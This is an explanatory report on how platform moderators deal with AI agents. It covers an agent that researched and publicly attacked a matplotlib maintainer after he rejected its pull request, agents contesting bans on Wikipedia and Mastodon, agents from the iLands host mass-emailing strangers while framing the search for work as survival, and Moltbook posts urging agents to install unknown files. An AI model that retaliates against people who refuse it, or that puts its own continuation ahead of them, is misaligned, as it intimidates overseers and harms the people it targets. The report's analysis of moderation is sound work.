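People have long lashed out at moderators, and an angry human contributor could have written the attack on Shambaugh. Unlike a typical insult between users, it targeted someone who was applying a project's rule. If maintainers come to expect a public attack whenever they close an agent's submission, some will hesitate to close the next one, and the project's policy will weaken even though no one has changed it. Shambaugh said he could handle a blog post, but thought the same attack would work today "against the right person".

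Researching a target has also become easier. The agent searched Shambaugh's record with a handful of commands, and it went from submission to public attack in about two hours. A determined person could have done the same work, but would have needed enough motivation to spend an evening on it over a rejected 36% speedup. Using an agent costs only a small amount in computing, and not much more if the next maintainer also refuses.

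The attack persuaded some readers. Shambaugh informally estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, generally where people had linked directly to its blog rather than to his account or the full thread. Readers who saw only the attack would have had to leave the blog and read the GitHub discussion to learn that the project reserved such tasks for beginners.

In both cases the agent published on a site that the people who had refused it did not control. Matplotlib's maintainers could delete a comment in their own project but could not remove a page from the agent's blog. Wikipedia's administrators had even less control, since they could close the talk page but could not stop the story from moving to a blog and to Moltbook. GitHub hosted both blogs, so in the matplotlib case it could have dealt with the thread, the account and the attack if anyone had asked. The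 Wikipedia dispute involved at least three organisations, none of which had the whole record.

A warning to a human harasser reaches the person who has to change, but a warning to the matplotlib agent would have gone to the agent first, because it read its own notifications and its operator had told it to answer them alone. The operator might still have heard about the warning, since the agent did pass on the angry reactions, but the operator's only reply to those was the remark about acting more professionally. tom-assistant wrote that Jacobs did not review the Wikipedia edits before they went live and found out about them the way the editors did. Within days, somebody had apparently changed the agent's code, which suggests he was following the dispute by then. Both operators found out quickly, and neither responded by switching the agent off. If an operator had left an agent alone for a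 month, a warning could easily reach nobody.

### Which reports the platforms could have received

On GitHub, Shambaugh could have reported the post and the comment linking to it as harassment. GitHub's rule treats criticism of a project more leniently than a personal attack, and the post contained both, so a reviewer who read only its complaint about contribution policy might have left it up. The passages on Shambaugh's supposed insecurity are much stronger grounds for removal. GitHub also requires a human to create the account, so someone could have reported the account too if the agent had registered it, but the operator's statement does not make clear who signed up.

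Shambaugh instead asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub's staff not to delete the account, to preserve a public record. The account then became inactive. It is unclear from his posts whether GitHub or the operator was responsible.

The request not to delete the account shows a problem with the usual sanctions. Removing an abusive account normally helps its target, but this account's history was the main evidence that an agent had been active, and the activity analysis depended on it. Freezing the account and hiding the attack would have protected Shambaugh's reputation while preserving that evidence.

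Wikipedia's editors had more enforcement options and used most of them. Reviewers could flag the text as AI-generated, an administrator could block the account as an unapproved bot, and the community could withdraw talk-page access when the discussion turned into accusations. Editors could take these steps without deciding whether the agent was retaliating, because the account had already broken the rule requiring bots to be approved.

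The string of characters was improvised outside this process. It targeted the model rather than the account, and it seems to have stopped working once the operator changed the code. Even a reliable string would make a poor official sanction, because it could also stop a permitted agent that read the page.

Editors named in *The Interrogation* could have reported the post to GitHub, but the report would probably have failed because the post criticises how they handled a dispute and concedes their main point.

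### Harassment with an unusual author?

A moderator could fairly object that the matplotlib case was harassment whether its author was a human or an agent. The harm to the target is the same, and existing rules on personal attacks already cover it. A target can also report harassment without proving that an agent was responsible.

The objection is less convincing about what a reviewer should do next. An ordinary harassment report would not normally show the refusal that came before the attack. To prevent a repeat, the reviewer would need to reach whoever could change the agent's instructions or turn it off, and an automated warning to the account may not do that. Adding a question to the harassment report, such as whether the account is an agent whose request the user had refused, could give the reviewer both facts. That is a smaller change than a new category, and these two cases do not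 show that it would be inadequate.

The Wikipedia case also shows a risk of creating a separate category. If "retaliation" covered any complaint from an agent about the person who blocked it, moderators could use the rule to dismiss appeals they found annoying. This would most harm humans mistaken for agents, because their protests would look like further violations. Any definition would have to require hostile conduct, such as personal attacks, threats or invented accusations, and still allow disagreement with a sanction, even at length.

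### Did a person prompt it?

In a comment on Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026), Daniel Feenberg argued that nobody can call the matplotlib agent autonomous without seeing its prompt. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* gives a broader reason for doubt, noting that much of the supposedly remarkable agent behaviour on Moltbook was plainly human. Shambaugh cites an early estimate from Tsinghua University that humans posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook.

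These doubts are reasonable, and the Wikipedia operator's admission strengthens them. They matter most for claims about what AI systems do unprompted, which researchers can test better in laboratories than by reading blogs. They also affect how much blame the operator deserves, because ordering an agent to attack someone is harassment, while never checking what it does is a failure of supervision. The law may or may not treat the two alike.

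Whether the agent acted autonomously matters much less for the immediate decision about the post. Shambaugh would have faced the same accusations either way, and the research behind them would have taken just as little effort. A platform that had to establish autonomy before acting would also have to rely on the operator's word, since the operator holds the logs and has good reason to blame the agent. It makes more sense to act on the conduct first and consider the operator's explanation when deciding how severe the sanction should be.

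### What two cases can show about frequency

At least two cases occurred through November 2026, or at least one under a strict definition that excludes the Wikipedia complaint. The true total is unknown and can't be inferred from the number of reports in a database, because several reports may cover one incident. The AI Incident Database lists six reports for the matplotlib incident, at least four of which are Shambaugh's own posts about it.

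Nobody knows how many agents were contributing to software projects or encyclopedias in early 2026, or how often people refused them, so these cases can't show how often agents retaliate. Some refusals caused no trouble. On 19 March, Wikipedia editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and used home internet connections to hide its location. It stopped when they blocked it and, as far as The Wikipedian reports, never complained.

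The cases that become known are also unusual. Both agents kept public blogs, which gave reporters something to quote, and Shambaugh recognised an OpenClaw agent at once and had time to document what it did. A maintainer who received the same abuse from an agent with an ordinary name and no blog would probably report an angry human, which would make the known cases an undercount. Press interest, however, can make one quarrel look like a trend.

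The two cases are connected. The Wikipedia agent's blog had a rule based on the matplotlib incident, and the index of its posts, *Tom's Notes* (tom-assistant, 2026), includes "What Would I Do If Someone Rejected My PR For Being AI?" (a PR, or pull request, is a code submission). Before the second incident began, the agent's operator knew about the first, its notes covered it, or both. Later agents can read about the two incidents.

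The cases show that an agent with a fairly ordinary configuration can research and publicly attack someone within hours of a refusal, and that its operator may leave it running afterwards. Estimating how often this happens would require a sample of refusals. A large software project could list every agent submission it closed over several months and check what each account did next, including on other sites. Even a few hundred closed submissions would give better evidence of frequency than another collection of memorable incidents.

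## Case reports: agents that return after a ban or contest it

In August and September 2026, volunteer administrators of Mastodon servers rejected large numbers of automated sign-ups, and some of the rejected agents wrote back to object or ask for another chance. These cases give a first look at how agents respond to rejection, but they can't show how often agents respond this way, because most of the evidence is short public posts by administrators who were busy clearing a queue.

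Mastodon servers exchange posts with each other and with servers that run compatible software, in a network called the fediverse. An agent that loses its account on one server can therefore join another and still reach many of the same people.

### Applications written by a model

Automated sign-ups predate AI agents. In May 2023, Krebs on Security (2023) reported that registrations at mastodon.social, the largest Mastodon server, had jumped from about three a minute to 900 a minute during a cryptocurrency spam campaign. *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (Spiegel, 2026), a Japanese blog post on Mastodon spam, reports that as spam accounts multiplied from 2024, the recommended stopgap was to approve each new account by hand.

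Manual approval works only if moderators can recognise false applications. Kyle Kingsbury, who writes as aphyr, helps run a server for about 600 people in the queer leather community. It asks each applicant for a sentence or two about their connection to the community, and in almost six years only a handful of spam accounts had got past the question. Kingsbury's *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* describes an applicant named "mrfr" who, in mid-2025, sent a plausible answer that mentioned consent and several specific interests. Kingsbury found the wording slightly machine-like but approved the account because some real applicants write the same way. A few hours later, the account posted an advertisement for a report on graphene batteries.

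Other servers, including one with seven users, received applications from accounts with the same name, each application tailored to the server's theme. Kingsbury strongly suspected that a market-research company or its subcontractor was using a language model to assess each server and write a matching application. Moderators recognised the campaign when they compared notes, because the accounts shared a name and linked to the same website.

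Kingsbury doesn't mention any of these accounts objecting to their removal, but would "not at all be surprised" if later bots contested moderation decisions by email.

### The wave of August and September 2026

On 30 August 2026, Szell (2026), an administrator of the server datasci.social, wrote that attempted sign-ups had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks and blamed AI bots. The server added a rule, "Only human users", with the comment that the bots wouldn't care. Szell gave no raw numbers, and on a small server an increase of that size could mean a dozen attempts a day instead of one.

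In the second week of September, administrators across the fediverse began discussing bulk registrations that they called "Boom Protocol", after a term connected with the accounts. One administrator rejected dozens by hand before setting up a filter, which blocked 59 attempts in about eight hours. IFTAS's *"Boom Protocol" Spam* (2026), an advice page from a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, warned that the attack's methods had changed several times within days and that each countermeasure had soon stopped working. It asked administrators to share their defences privately, because whoever was responsible might be reading their posts and adapting.

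IFTAS lists the episode under "GenAI Agentic bulk account creation" but doesn't explain why it believes agents were involved. A person who read the administrators' posts and rewrote a script each evening would have produced much the same pattern. The administrator with the filter assumed a person was responsible, asking "What is wrong with this person?" The size of the wave doesn't show that agents were involved either, since scripts produced 900 registrations a minute in 2023.

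The damage is easier to establish than the cause. Spiegel points out that fake applications bury genuine ones when they pile up in an approval queue. Mastodon's engineers said a remedy would probably require deep changes to the sign-up process, which might prevent existing apps from registering new users. On 21 September, the administrator's account on the Italian server mastodon.uno (amministratore, 2026) reported that an attack by AI bots had knocked another server, poliverso.org, offline several times in a few days. The same account said some better-equipped servers had overcome the problem.

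A moderator of wandering.shop, posting as proprietor (2026), said the server had avoided these problems because it makes newcomers "knock first". That may be right, but Kingsbury's server also required this and still had problems.

### Agents that wrote back

On 7 September, the administrator of the Welsh server toot.wales, who posts as jaz (2026), complained of "being rules-lawyered" by an AI agent. The agent had tried to create an account and was appealing its suspension. Its appeal listed four practices that it said the server's policy prohibited, including mirroring content and automated hashtag posting, and said they were "none of them things I did". The agent also emailed the server's help line. Kingsbury had predicted this kind of behavior about fourteen months earlier.

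If the agent summarised the policy correctly, the rules prohibited certain kinds of automated posting but not agent accounts as such, and a human making the same appeal would have had a fair point. By 16 September, jaz had updated the policy to tell agents that the server charges $100 to process an account and $10 for each email.

An agent called Arkady signed up before reading the new terms. Before posting anything, it emailed to apologise and ask for its account to be deleted, explaining that it could not pay the charges and name a human owner as the policy required. It is unclear from the email which requirement was the obstacle. Naming an owner seems more useful to a moderator, because it provides someone to contact if the agent misbehaves.

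On the same day, stux (2026), the administrator of mstdn.social, wrote that agents had ignored a rule against them. stux replaced the rule with similar charges in euros, hoping to recover some of the "massive costs" the agents had caused. Neither administrator mentioned receiving a payment. A bill sent after registration is hard to collect. A fee that everyone pays before joining at least keeps out those who won't pay, though it also excludes some people who can't afford it. In a comment on Kingsbury's post, the software developer Tim Bray said that the server CoSocial.ca charges all its members $50 a year, and he doubted that any existing spam business could survive that.

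Arkady's withdrawal is a small counterexample to Szell's view that bots don't care about rules. Agents that read a policy and decide not to apply leave no trace, so administrators mostly encounter agents that ignored the policy or never read it.

*ИИ-агенты вышли искать работу и первым делом сломали электронную почту* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes other agents that sent Mastodon administrators personal requests to register after the administrators had blocked their automated attempts. One bot tried to register 19 times. The report presents this as part of a wave of unsolicited messages from iLands, an agent host whose agents look for paid work. In *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* (Koebler, 2026), the founder of iLands says there was "no platform directive or human orchestration" behind its agents' emails. Antipov does not name the servers or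 the agents, so it is hard to check whether all the agents came from iLands.

### Returning, moving and appealing

Registering again after a ban, joining a different server and filing an appeal are different acts. Only the first is plainly ban evasion, though a frustrated administrator could reasonably describe all three as agents refusing to accept the ban.

The bot with 19 attempts comes closest to an agent returning after a ban, but the server seems to have blocked its registrations rather than removed an established account. An agent that gets an unclear error message may also repeat a failed step without detecting that it was refused. The Boom Protocol registrations are stronger evidence of evasion, because they kept arriving in altered form after administrators blocked earlier versions, but it is less clear that an agent was responsible. None of these reports documents an identified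 agent that lost an account and returned to the same server under another name.

*What Happened When mastodon.social Suspended My AI Agent Account* describes a different response. Andy, who wrote the post, describes itself as an agent built on Claude. Mastodon.social suspended its account on the grounds that the server "does not host generative AI accounts", although the account was labelled as automated. In one of the posts the moderators cited, Andy had openly explained that it kept memory files and took direction from an operator. Andy called the policy coherent and said it was not complaining. It wrote that it still had accounts on seven other servers, most of which were "fine with me being there".

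The agent's own list doesn't support that last claim. The agent could confirm only one working account, on toot.wales. Three registrations were incomplete, and it couldn't get into the other three accounts. An unfinished registration doesn't show whether a server accepts agents. The post is undated, so the toot.wales account may predate the charges.

An agent banned from a server that doesn't permit agents isn't evading the ban when it uses an account on a server that does. Mastodon.social's stated reason for its ban concerned which accounts it hosts, and the agent had opened its accounts on other servers before the ban. It would be evasion if a server had banned an agent for harassing its members and the agent then used an outside account to contact the same people. The first server's moderators could then block the outside account locally and report it to the server that hosts it.

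Changing servers can also help an operator avoid scrutiny. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) describes a Russian state-sponsored propaganda network that moderators had tracked for more than a year on Mastodon and compatible servers. In November 2026, the network moved its account creation to servers that use the AT Protocol, which Bluesky also uses, and chose ones with open registration and possibly no monitoring. IFTAS doesn't attribute this campaign to autonomous agents, but an agent's operator could do the same. A moderator can distinguish this from Andy's situation by asking whether the new server knowingly accepts such accounts and whether the conduct that led to the removal continues there.

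An appeal is nearly the opposite of evasion, since it asks the moderators to lift the ban and leaves it in place while they decide. The toot.wales agent appealed through the procedure the software offers every suspended account. It also emailed the help line, which was a nuisance, and repeated emails after a final answer would be spam, but neither would count as returning after a ban.

### What a ban attaches to

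Account bans work on people partly because many don't bother to set up a new profile and find their followers again. A new agent has few followers to lose, and its operator can have it register again for a few cents' worth of computing.

Removing the account also leaves the agent intact. Andy's memory files presumably survived the suspension, as an OpenClaw agent's folder would. On iLands, the host keeps an agent's memory. In a statement that Smith (2026) reposted, the founder said that agents there have "identities, memory, relationships", and that an agent that runs out of money enters a recoverable state called Deep Rest. If running out of money doesn't end an agent, losing a Mastodon account shouldn't either.

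A server could instead ban the agent itself, meaning its particular instructions and memory. This matches how moderators talk. If Arkady came back next month under another username and remembered its exchange with jaz, most people would say that Arkady had returned. But moderators can't see an agent's instructions or memory, so they would have to rely on its style or on what it says about itself. That would mostly catch candid agents like Andy. An operator could also delete the memory, change the name and start again with the same goal. This would arguably create a new agent that the ban didn't cover, and the server would have the same problem as before.

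Banning the operator makes the most sense because the operator is the one who can decide not to start another agent. The main difficulty is identifying the operator, which toot.wales tries to solve in advance by requiring a named owner. A ban on the operator can also be too broad, since someone whose agent spammed a server may have had an ordinary personal account there for years. The server could prohibit that person from running agents and leave the personal account alone, unless the person ordered the spam or ignored a warning about it.

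Servers that exclude all agents can avoid much of the difficulty of identifying one that returns after a ban. On datasci.social or mastodon.social, any agent account breaks the rule, so a moderator only has to establish that an agent runs the new account, not that it is the same agent. Identifying a returning agent matters most on servers that accept some agents and have banned others.

### Complaints under the Digital Services Act

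Besides requiring statements of reasons, the Digital Services Act gives users of online platforms a right to contest moderation decisions. Article 20 requires a platform to accept complaints, electronically and free of charge, for at least six months after it removes a user's content or suspends an account. The platform must handle complaints diligently, reverse unfounded decisions and give reasons for the outcome. Qualified staff must supervise complaint handling, and the platform may not decide complaints solely by automated means.

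Article 19 exempts small companies, broadly those with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover. The complaint rules therefore apply to X and Meta but almost certainly to none of the volunteer servers described here. A covered platform could not charge $10 for an appeal, as toot.wales does. It might have more freedom when it refuses applications, since Article 20 lists decisions to suspend or terminate an account but doesn't mention declining to open one.

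The right to complain belongs to a "recipient of the service", which Article 3 defines as "any natural or legal person who uses an intermediary service". An agent is neither kind of person, so it has no such right of its own. Its operator may have one, because the definition does not require a person to do the typing, and someone who posts through an agent is probably still using the platform. If the operator requested or approved the appeal, the complaint is the operator's, written with software.

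The law is less clear when an agent opens an account and appeals its suspension without telling anyone. The operator may not have known the platform existed, and the Act doesn't address whether such a person has "used" it. Article 86 lets users appoint an organisation to exercise their rights, but only a non-profit body with a relevant purpose, so an agent can't qualify that way. A platform could ask the operator to confirm the complaint, but the request would have to be simple because Article 20 requires the complaint system to be easy to access.

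Article 23, on misuse, requires platforms to temporarily suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and to temporarily stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones. In both cases, the platform must give a warning first and assess the individual case, including the number of abuses, their share of the person's total activity, their gravity and, where possible, the person's intention. The article does not list ban evasion as a form of misuse, so platforms have to deal with it under their own terms.

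The toot.wales appeal would fall well short of misuse under Article 23, because it was a single complaint with an arguable point about a policy's wording. Suppose instead that one operator runs 50 agents and each files one hopeless appeal. If the operator is the complainant, all 50 appeals count together, and the platform can stop processing them after a warning. Counting each agent as a separate complainant would mean that none had complained "frequently". To act against the operator, the platform would first have to link the agents to that person, and then deliver the warning to them directly rather than to 50 mailboxes that only agents read.

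### Whether to hear an appeal that an agent wrote

Many moderators would like to delete such appeals unread, because an agent can write one in seconds, while a volunteer has to open the case, check the account's history and write an answer. One Boom Protocol filter blocked 59 sign-ups in eight hours. If each had led to an appeal that took five minutes to handle, the volunteers would have needed almost five hours to answer them all, and everyone else with a case in the queue would have waited longer.

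A moderator can't tell from a fluent, slightly stiff appeal who needs the account back. A person may have asked a chatbot for help, perhaps because the server's rules are in their second language. A rule against machine-sounding appeals would be worst for people wrongly banned as bots, because it would repeat the original mistake.

Platforms do ban real people by mistake. In a comment under the 2025 post, Kingsbury wrote that strictly rejecting suspected AI text gets real people banned, as had recently happened to several friends. In *Truth Social's Bots Keep Banning Us for Being a Bot* (2026), the small news site Bureaucracy Times reports that it twice lost its profile to an automated system that suspected it was a bot, and recovered it on appeal both times. Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI moderation has deleted Facebook and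 Instagram accounts by mistake, and that the only way to appeal is often through more AI. None of these sources gives an error rate, but they describe people who could regain their accounts only by appealing.

A wrongful ban also does much more harm than an unnecessary appeal. Five minutes of a volunteer's time matters, but Kingsbury worries about a person losing their connection to a community that may have no equivalent nearby. Demanding a legal name from everyone who appeals would reduce the number of agents, but on a server like Kingsbury's it would deter members who are not openly gay. A check that confirms a person is present without revealing who they are would do less harm.

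Moderators therefore have a strong reason to hear the first agent-written appeal against a decision, but only a weak reason to hear later ones. Mastodon already allows only one appeal per decision. A server could decide that appeal on its facts, whoever wrote it, and ignore emails to other addresses that repeat the same argument. If the rules exclude all agents and the appellant says it is an agent, the facts are not in dispute and a standard reply is enough. Volunteer moderators can then spend their time on appeals from appellants who say they are human.

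## Field studies: what large numbers of agents do together

By September 2026, AI agents hosted on iLands were emailing journalists, lawyers and academics around the world to look for paid work. Agents from the same host may also have pestered Mastodon administrators for accounts. One such email is easy to delete, but some people received dozens within days. These emails and three large studies of Moltbook, the forum for agents, give an idea of what happens when thousands of agents use the same service, which a dispute between one agent and one moderator can't show.

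### How iLands agents came to email strangers

Agents on iLands have to pay for their own computing. Each has a balance of tokens, and everything it does uses some up. These tokens are a currency, not the fragments of text that a language model processes. Kaixin Tang, the founder, has said that 1,000 tokens cover about a dollar of computing, that new agents start with 3,000 to 10,000, and that the average agent spends about 230 a day. At that rate, a starting balance would last about two to six weeks, and one $20 sale would pay for almost three more months if the agent kept the full price. Tang counted more than 27,000 agents, of which 173 had run out of tokens.

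Thousands of agents therefore had the same reason to look for customers, and the host had given them email. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the freelance writer Ernie Smith describes receiving more than a dozen offers in three days to do research for about $25 each. The first came from an agent that had found a historical error on Smith's website. *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes an agent called Yun, which had gone 26 days without an order and called looking for work "a survival mechanic for me". That phrase exaggerates the danger, since iLands describes running out of tokens as recoverable. Yun also said it had not pitched to one outlet because of its policy against AI-written submissions, so a published rule does deter some agents.

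Jeff Sebo, a New York University professor who works on AI consciousness and welfare, told Koebler that he received roughly 40 emails in the week after 9 September. Nearly all began by mentioning his research. A few only asked questions, but most asked for a donation or offered to work for pay. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. If each email came from a different agent, only about one in 675 iLands agents had written to him.

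In an apology to Sebo, Tang denied that iLands or any person had directed the emails. Nobody outside the company has checked this claim, and Tangermann could not verify Tang's identity. The claim is still plausible, because agents that search for people interested in AI agents will all find the same few researchers, and Sebo is an obvious choice.

### Why a rule on coordination may miss this

If Tang's account is right, the emails to Sebo are a case of parallel agent activity, in which many agents do the same thing to the same target without a shared instruction. The emails filled an inbox as a spam campaign would, but an investigator would find no one coordinating them.

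Like the hypothetical 200 agents that all correct one software project, the iLands agents would fall outside Meta's and X's coordination rules, because those rules apply only when there is a common controller and different users had set up the agents. The emails that Tangermann describes were also labeled in the subject line as sent by an AI agent. A moderator could review each of the 40 messages and find no violation.

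iLands, the host, designed an economy in which agents must earn money, gave them a way to contact strangers, and could see what they sent. These are good reasons to hold it responsible for fixing the problem. They are weaker reasons to treat it as a common controller and call the emails coordinated, since it apparently chose neither the recipients nor the messages. A platform that defined "coordinated" this broadly would also have trouble explaining to the owner of one polite agent why it had suspended the agent for taking part in a network.

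The controls that iLands discussed afterwards are more useful than the label. Koebler confirmed that the emails now have a link to unsubscribe from a single message or from all iLands email. Tang said the company was still reviewing three other measures: removing duplicate approaches by different agents, limiting how often agents may write, and letting people stop contact. The unsubscribe link requires the recipient to act and helps only after the first email. Removing duplicates would have helped Sebo most, because it depends on how many agents have approached one person rather than how many emails each agent has sent.

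The problem was also easier to recognise in email than it would be elsewhere. According to Smith, every message came from the iLands domain, so a recipient could filter them all with one rule. On a social network, the same agents would have separate accounts with nothing obvious in common. According to Tangermann, iLands claimed in August that more than 700 of its agents had accounts on X. X's rules require automated accounts to name an operator, but don't mention the host.

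A social network could instead count how many automated accounts contact the same person for the first time within a day, and hold back messages from any more of them once the number passes a limit. The limit would have to exempt ordinary accounts, because it would otherwise also hold back messages from the many people who write to someone after a news story, who are no more connected to one another than the agents are.

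### Moltbook's shared instructions

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and looks much like Reddit, with posts, comments, votes and topic communities. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) explains how agents come to post there. The owner installs a file instructing the agent to fetch a second file from Moltbook's server at regular intervals and follow it. The second file is a checklist for looking at the feed and optionally commenting or writing a post. The interval was several hours at first and 30 minutes from 5 February.

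Much of the similar behavior among Moltbook agents isn't strictly parallel activity, because the agents share an instruction. That instruction comes from the platform, not from someone running a campaign. Moltbook is therefore useful for studying how large groups of agents respond to rules, but poorly suited to studying what they would do without any.

### Voting and toxicity

Zerhoudi and colleagues collected 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments over 40 days, from 27 January to 9 March. They found that agents almost never downvote. The comments received 1,084 downvotes in total, and posts received 0.6% as many downvotes as upvotes. On Reddit, downvotes typically make up 10–20% of all votes.

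To measure toxicity, the researchers started with 44,376 posts that two people had labelled. A model converted each post into a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point, so that texts with similar meanings are close together. The researchers then found 20 typical points for each label and gave about 2.5 million other posts and comments the label of the nearest one. The method classed 3.1% of them as toxic, 17.3% as manipulative and 7.2% as malicious, a total of 27.6%.

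Ten of the 30,528 accounts in this part of the study wrote a fifth of that harmful material. They received 80,291 upvotes and 218 downvotes. A platform that relies on its users to downvote or report bad content would have had almost no warning about its ten worst accounts. It could have found them by how much they posted, since the busiest had produced more than 22,000 harmful items.

Zerhoudi and colleagues used archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files to compare agents' behaviour before and after six changes. On 8 February, Moltbook limited new agents to three posts and 20 comments in their first 24 hours, and their average number of first-day actions fell from 33 to 4. Around 1 March, Moltbook told agents in a new checklist not to post "just because it's been a while", and daily posts fell by 48%. Advice to upvote good posts had little effect while it stayed in a reference document.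 The researchers conclude that hard limits are effective but soft guidance is not.

However, the line about not posting is hard to call a hard limit, because it is ordinary advice in the checklist agents follow at every visit. New agents averaged 3.6 posts on their first day under a limit of three, so Moltbook may not have fully enforced that limit. Nearly three times as many agents joined in the period after the February change as in the period before it, and an influx of less active newcomers would lower the average under any rules. Controlled experiments on agent networks can rule out that possibility. The cautious reading is that where an instruction appears matters at least as much as how firmly it is worded.

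### Harmful posts

In *When Agents Talk*, Cheong, Davis, Garcia and colleagues (2026), all at the AI security company 10a Labs, looked for security threats in 228,684 Moltbook posts. About 39,500 accounts made these posts between 28 January and 13 February. The researchers used a language model to sort the posts into harmless and harmful, and then to divide the harmful ones into three classes.

| Class | Posts | Share of all posts |
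|---|---|---|
| Toxic: open harassment or hate | 8,453 | 3.7% |
| Manipulative: pressure, false authority, fear appeals | 29,449 | 12.9% |
| Malicious: scams, theft of passwords, harmful commands | 3,378 | 1.5% |
| Harmful, with no class assigned | 513 | 0.2% |
| All harmful posts | 41,793 | 18.3% |

The headline figure of 18.3% falls to 5.4% without the manipulative class, which makes up 70% of the harmful posts. When specialists checked about 400 posts by hand, they disagreed with the model most often about this class, and Cheong and colleagues warn that it may be too broad. Its definition covers "anti-human" rhetoric, so an agent playing a robot rebel for an audience of other agents could count as manipulative.

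The evidence for the malicious posts is stronger because a security specialist reviewed them. Some told agents to install a file from an unknown server or to route all their language model requests through a stranger's computer, which would let the stranger read them. These posts appeared in ordinary discussions about how to run an agent. Cheong and colleagues didn't measure how many agents followed the instructions.

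The Passau study used nearly the same definitions and found almost five times the share of malicious content. It also included comments and covered a longer period, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But the size of the gap suggests that the results depend heavily on how content is classified, and I'd hesitate to quote either number as the rate at which agents misbehave.

The details on individual groups of posts are more useful for moderation. Two accounts wrote the largest group of malicious posts, roughly 207 messages promoting a trading scam. In another group, 112 accounts posted cryptocurrency scam links, about once each. Ordinary limits on repeated posting would catch the trading scam but miss the scam links. Moderators also can't tell from the posts alone whether one person opened all 112 accounts or many people's agents picked up the same link.

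*When Agents Talk* also describes two floods of spam that the same two accounts, probably controlled by one operator, posted on 31 January. The floods totalled 7,179 posts, including 4,999 nearly identical ones in the peak minute. If the model classed them all as harmful, that operator was responsible for about a sixth of the harmful posts in the study.

### Measuring the rhythm of posts

Moltbook is supposed to be for agents only, but its design let people post through an agent's account, and an owner can also tell an agent what to write. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to separate prompted agents from those acting alone by analyzing the timing of 226,938 posts from 55,932 agents over 14 days. Li expected agents left alone to post at even intervals, because they wake on a timer, and agents prompted by people to post at irregular ones.

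The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts, divided by their mean:

ratio = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean gap

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps typically are from their average. Suppose a regular account leaves gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours. The mean is 4, so the differences from the mean are −1, 0, 0 and 1. Their squares average 0.5, and the square root, about 0.7, is the standard deviation. Dividing it by the mean gives a ratio of 0.18. An irregular account with gaps of 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 14 hours also has a mean of 4, but its standard deviation is 5.8, which gives a ratio of 1.44. Dividing by the mean lets us compare accounts that post hourly with accounts that post daily.

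Li treats a ratio below 0.5 as a sign of autonomy and a ratio above 1.0 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% fell into the autonomous range, 54.8% into the human-influenced range, and the rest in between. The other 82% of accounts had posted too rarely to classify. The 54% that Shambaugh cited for Moltbook probably comes from this result. If so, it is a share of the accounts Li could classify, not of all activity, and "human-influenced" includes real agents whose owners sometimes told them what to do.

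### What the ratio can get wrong

A low ratio over many posts is fairly good evidence that an account runs on a schedule, but a high ratio is much weaker evidence that a person is intervening, because an agent can also produce one on its own.

| Account | Gaps (hours) | Mean | Standard deviation | Ratio | Li's reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts at nearly every check | 3, 4, 4, 5 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.18 | Autonomous |
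| Posts in bursts | 0.5, 0.5, 1, 14 | 4 | 5.8 | 1.44 | Human-influenced |
| Wakes every 4 hours, but has nothing to post at eight checks in a row | 4, 4, 4, 36 | 12 | 13.9 | 1.15 | Human-influenced |

Moltbook's own timer change on 5 February, in the middle of Li's 14-day period, could have had the same effect. An agent that posted at every check, with ten four-hour gaps before the change and forty half-hour gaps after it, would have a ratio of 1.17. It would be counted as human-influenced even though it had followed its instructions perfectly.

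Zerhoudi and colleagues examined 100 of the most active agents and classed the timing of 99 as irregular, although most of these acted faster than any person could. The busiest carried out 58,995 actions, with a median gap of 0.012 seconds between them. The result shows that uneven timing is common among programs. It doesn't show that Li misclassified the same accounts, because Li used only posts, while Zerhoudi and colleagues also counted comments.

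Li's main check on the method used a shutdown of Moltbook, which went offline after a security breach for what Li gives as 44 hours. Every owner then had to reconnect their agent. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular, compared with 36.9% overall. But the 36.9% roughly matches Li's earlier classification of a smaller sample, and the difference is smaller against the newer figure of 54.8%. Li also writes elsewhere in the paper that the regular agents resumed posting before people re-engaged, which is the opposite order. A quick return shows only that an owner was paying attention, and an attentive owner may still let the agent write its own posts.

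Other supporting evidence has also weakened. In the earlier version, accounts with irregular timing also posted more promotional material and more often belonged to throwaway accounts on X. With the larger sample, Li found no significant link between timing and either promotional posting or throwaway ownership.

### Where the viral episodes began

Moltbook became famous for agents that claimed to be conscious, founded a religion about crustaceans and called for the end of humanity. Li searched for the first post in each of six such episodes and classified its author. Three authors had irregular timing, one fell in the middle range and two had no usable classification, so none was clearly autonomous.

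This finding is weaker than it sounds because only 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous. If the four classifiable authors had been drawn at random from all classified accounts, there would have been about a 51% chance that none was autonomous. Li also found that five of the six themes became at least 2.4 times less common after the restart, which might mean they depended on people's efforts. But one of the five was the phrase "my human", which Moltbook's own instructions had suggested, and interest in a week-old joke can fade without a shutdown.

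Nobody has shown that any of these episodes started without a person, so a dramatic post from an agent account is poor evidence of what agents do when left alone. A reported threat against humanity may be a joke by the agent's owner. Timing can help moderators decide which accounts to look at first, but it shouldn't decide a ban or whether to treat a post as the operator's own words. An operator can easily make prompted posts look autonomous by scheduling prompts at even intervals, or make autonomous posts look prompted by adding random delays to the agent's timer.

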